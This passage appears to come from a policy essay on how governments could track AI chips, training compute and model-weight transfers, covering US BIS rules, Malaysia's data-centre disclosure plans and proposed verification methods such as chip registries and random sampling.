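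A US federal proposal came closer to a customs declaration for computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, proposed it in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on clusters of connected chips that could do at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The reports would also have covered plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

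The reporting duty would have applied only to "covered U.S. persons", according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. It rested mainly on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and it never took effect. Another Commerce proposal from 2024 would have made US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. That proposal would have covered a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, but not one renting from a Malaysian firm in Johor.

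### Renting chips across a border

Until recently, US export rules seemed to allow that second kind of rental. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where firms built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

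This looks like displacement, except that the companies involved thought it was legal. Smuggling may also account for some of the chip imports, so trade figures alone can't show how much of the demand came from renters.

The rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. Malaysia's chip list uses the same measure. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

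If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 chips would take about a year to do 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to do 10²⁶. The limit is therefore low enough to catch a customer long before it could train a leading model, as long as the data centre knows who the customer is.

The rule anticipates several ways in which a record could be incomplete:

- It covers access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
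- It applies to chips already abroad if a data centre later starts using them for restricted customers.
- It adds up computing across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share work as a single whole.

BIS also expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply this information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Cloud-customer checks are therefore in force, but only for exports of controlled chips. A data centre that already serves restricted customers above the limit has until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

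The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. BIS says its existing rules have banned these rentals since 2023, which contradicts its earlier advice. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. A company challenging the rule could cite both facts.

In practice, a data centre may not know who uses its chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. A third company, YTL, owned the building. If the report is right, a declaration from YTL could name Speedmatrix correctly and still omit Alibaba, much as the Rotterdam declaration omitted India.

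Malaysia's trade ministry had no details of data centres' Chinese customers in November 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said this was understandable because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Companies that only rent out space and power may know little about who ultimately uses the computers.

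### Matching sales, sites, power and runs

No agency yet has the records to screen computing the way customs screens cargo. Researchers have proposed measures that would supply many of these records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Seven included a registry of chip locations, five included reports on computing use, and two included checks on cloud customers.

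Suppose that manufacturers have sold 1,000,000 advanced chips and that owners have registered 930,000 of them. The other 70,000 are the equivalent of uncovered traffic. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the time they need for 10²⁶ operations is

10²⁶ ÷ (70,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or about 41 days

A registry that covers 93 percent of chips could therefore miss enough to train a model at ten times the EU threshold in six weeks. The quarterly US reports might have missed the cluster too. If those 4 × 10¹⁴ operations are 40 percent of each chip's theoretical maximum, the maximum for 70,000 chips is 7 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is below the proposed limit for clusters.

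The 41-day estimate is for one owner with all 70,000 chips working and connected. In practice, some chips would be broken or in a warehouse, and some owners would be late with their paperwork. The agency could draw 300 of the missing serial numbers at random from the manufacturers' sales records and trace them. If it found innocent explanations for 240, it could estimate that between 11,000 and 17,000 chips were really missing. With 14,000 chips, the midpoint of that range, the same training run would take about 207 days.

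Real records are worse than those in the example. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace all but roughly a million. Even when the owner is known, the site may not be. A separate Epoch AI project, which looked only for large facilities, identified data centres holding 15 percent of the chips.

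The agency would next compare each site's registered chips with its electricity use. Malaysia plans to collect both figures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The trade minister said some companies had rented space in data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. A lasting fall in a site's power use could be a sign of such re-exports, but it could also mean the site had lost a customer.

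Power use gives only a rough count of the chips at a site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. If the true figure ranges from 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts, depending on the model and the cooling, a site that draws 10 megawatts could have between 7,700 and 12,500 chips. If its operator registered 8,000 chips but had 12,000, the declaration would still be consistent with the site's power use. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that this variation and the lack of physical audits could undermine the Malaysian plan.

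The last comparison is between what a site could have computed and what its operator declared. A site with 50,000 chips can do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Suppose the operator declares training runs that add up to 9 × 10²⁵ operations and says the chips spent the rest of the time answering customers' questions. That leaves about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the operator lied about how they were used, they could have trained a model well above the EU threshold, and neither the registry nor the power data would show it.

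*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that inspectors could check the operator's account by rerunning some of the declared computing. Suppose the operator's records divide a quarter's computing into 10,000 equal pieces, and inspectors rerun 300 of them, chosen at random, and get the declared result each time. By the rule of three, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the pieces are false. The check uses 3 percent as much computing as the original work. But in this example, 1 percent of a quarter's computing is 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

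After these comparisons, the agency would inspect the sites with the largest unexplained differences and a random sample of the others. The random inspections matter because an operator's chip registrations, power use and declarations could all be consistent even if the operator were lying about what the chips did.

### Sampling chips instead of containers

Random inspection could work much better for large training runs than it does for contraband. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his plan, firmware (software built into the hardware) on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights the chip is training. Inspectors take a random sample of an owner's chips and read the snapshots. The owner supplies a record of each training run, and the inspectors check that the snapshots match it and that the run obeyed the rules.

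The method works because a large run leaves traces on many chips. In the example with 930,000 registered chips, an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations in 41 days would need 70,000 of them, or 7.5 percent. A random sample of 40 chips would include at least one of these about 96 percent of the time. If the developer spread the run over a year, the run would need only about 7,900 chips, and inspectors would have to sample 350 for a 95 percent chance of including one. By comparison, random checks at the imagined port would miss nearly all the violating containers.

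These figures assume that the snapshots survive until the inspection, that inspectors can recognise an undeclared run from one chip, and that the sample comes from a complete list of chips. Shavit pointed out that without a check on who owns which chips, a developer could secretly acquire many and train on them. Inspectors would never sample those unregistered chips, which is the same zero-probability problem as in the square-root rule.

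More recent papers focus on finding such chips. Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would require continuous checks at declared sites, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, monitoring would begin at clusters equivalent to 16 H100s.

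A site would have to be about 600 times larger than that before satellites could reliably spot it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s are still mostly detectable, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of their size. Smaller sites use the same equipment as hotels and supermarkets. The 10,000-H100 figure depends on a single study. Its software for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but owners could make their sites harder to find.

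At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a site with 10,000 chips could pass the EU threshold in 29 days and reach 10²⁶ operations in 289 days. A site just too small for satellites to find could therefore train a model above the EU threshold.

Random visits would not help much in finding a single hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, so inspectors could eventually visit them all. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If one of 30,000 sites was violating the rules, 3,000 random visits would have a 10 percent chance of including it. A hidden site also might not be on any list of data centres.

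A developer might also split a run between several small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods for training across distant sites could make small clusters useful for large runs, so an agency could no longer safely exempt them. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accept that this makes inspections for hidden clusters less effective, but argue that whistleblower programmes and records of who has owned each chip could still work, because neither depends on the size of the site.

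AI chips would be easier to track from the factory than most cargo because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that governments could track new chips fairly reliably, even if they could not find all the old ones.

Their conclusion covers only what is technically possible, not the legal, commercial and political obstacles. The Malaysian experience suggests that these obstacles come first. The ministry lacks customer lists because the operators never had to collect or share them, not because the technology is missing.

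### The engineers who trained models in Malaysia

Even a complete record of computing use would not show where the finished model went. According to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of data. They reportedly used the data to build AI models in Malaysian data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, and planned to take the models back to China.

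The export declarations for the chips could have been accurate. The chips went to Malaysia and, as far as the story indicates, stayed there. The rental was international but involved no shipment of goods, so customs would not have had a record of it. The drives passed through an airport, but an officer who opened the luggage would have found ordinary computer equipment.

Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It added that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under that law. Malaysia issued its directive on chip exports the following month, but the directive would not have covered this case, because nobody was exporting the chips.

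The story is evidence that someone thought the trip was worthwhile, but it does not show how common the practice is. AFP reports a plan to take the models to China, not that they arrived. The US remote-access rule would now cover the rental if it exceeded the limit, but no equivalent US rule covers taking the models to China.

### The US control on model weights

The United States briefly had such a rule on paper. In January 2025, BIS added a control on the weights of certain advanced models to its export regulations as part of the broader AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It also exempted unpublished models that were weaker than the best published ones. Companies from the United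 States and certain allies could export controlled weights to most countries without applying for a licence.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although people often describe the announcement as its withdrawal. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision, confirmed that the rule was still formally in effect. GAO also found that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress.

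The remote-access rule removed the control on 19 November 2026, along with a related provision on foreign-made weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). No US export control now covers a model's weights simply because the model is very advanced, though other export rules, such as those on weapons programmes, may still apply to a particular transfer.

The control might not have caught the Malaysian project even if Commerce had enforced it. Training with 10²⁶ operations would have taken 70,000 chips about six weeks, and renting that many chips without attracting attention would have been hard. Smaller models would have fallen below the threshold. Anyone already hiding the work from the US government would also have been unlikely to apply for a licence.

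It would probably have mainly affected companies that meant to comply. The package included security conditions for storing the most advanced US models abroad, so a developer that wanted to run one of these models in a foreign data centre would have had to protect the weights there. That could have made theft less likely, even if it revealed no transfers.

### Who could declare a transfer

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. A copy fits on a single portable drive. It could also be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes, without passing through customs.

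Three parties might report a transfer of model weights. One is the developer, which could make the most complete declaration because it knows what the file is and why it is moving. However, it could not report a theft it had not noticed, and it might copy its own weights between data centres so often that reporting every copy would make the unusual ones hard to find.

A cloud host would be a useful second source because its records are separate from the developer's. It can measure how much data leaves, but customers encrypt their files and expect the host not to read them. Suppose a host sees 100,000 transfers of at least a terabyte each month, mostly things like backups and video, and one of them contains undeclared weights. Even if a warning sign multiplied the odds by 100, the probability that a flagged transfer contained the weights would be only 0.1 percent.

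The recipient knows what arrived, so an honest customer's report could confirm the developer's. But a recipient that is itself the violator won't file a report, and it may be in a country that does not require one.

Matching the developer's report with the recipient's is also less informative than matching reports of nuclear material. Shipping uranium reduces the sender's stock, and an inspector can weigh what remains. A developer still has the same weights after sending a copy, so an inspector cannot detect the transfer by checking the developer's stock. The recipient can also make more copies, and each one starts a new route that may have no record.

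For this reason, it would probably be better to declare storage sites than individual transfers. The developer would list every data centre that holds the weights, and each host would confirm its entry. Auditors could visit a random sample of the sites and check who has access. This works like a chip registry, except that nobody has a full count of the copies. If auditors find 930,000 of the 1,000,000 chips on a manufacturer's list, they know that 70,000 are missing, but finding all 12 declared copies of a model would not rule out an undeclared one.

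Discovering a transfer late is also less useful for model weights than for cargo. Customs officers have days or weeks to stop a container at sea, and can still seize the goods if they find them after arrival. Once weights have been copied abroad, seizing one drive does not show that the recipient has no other copy. Enforcement therefore has to rely more on restricting access to the weights, and less on inspection, than it does for cargo.

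Once a model's weights are published, there is little reason to declare transfers of them. Anyone can download the weights, so the developer does not know where they go and a government gains little from asking. The 2025 control therefore exempted published models. It also exempted unpublished models weaker than the best open model, so its coverage could shrink without any change in the law. If six unpublished models were above the threshold and a new open model surpassed four of them, the control would then have applied to only two.

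Declarations about training remain useful for open models. A developer that plans to publish a model above the EU threshold still has to notify the Commission, which can examine the model while there is time to ask for changes. After publication, an agency that wanted to identify the model's large-scale users would have to rely on records of chips and data centres, because running a trillion-parameter model for many users takes many chips and a lot of data-centre capacity.
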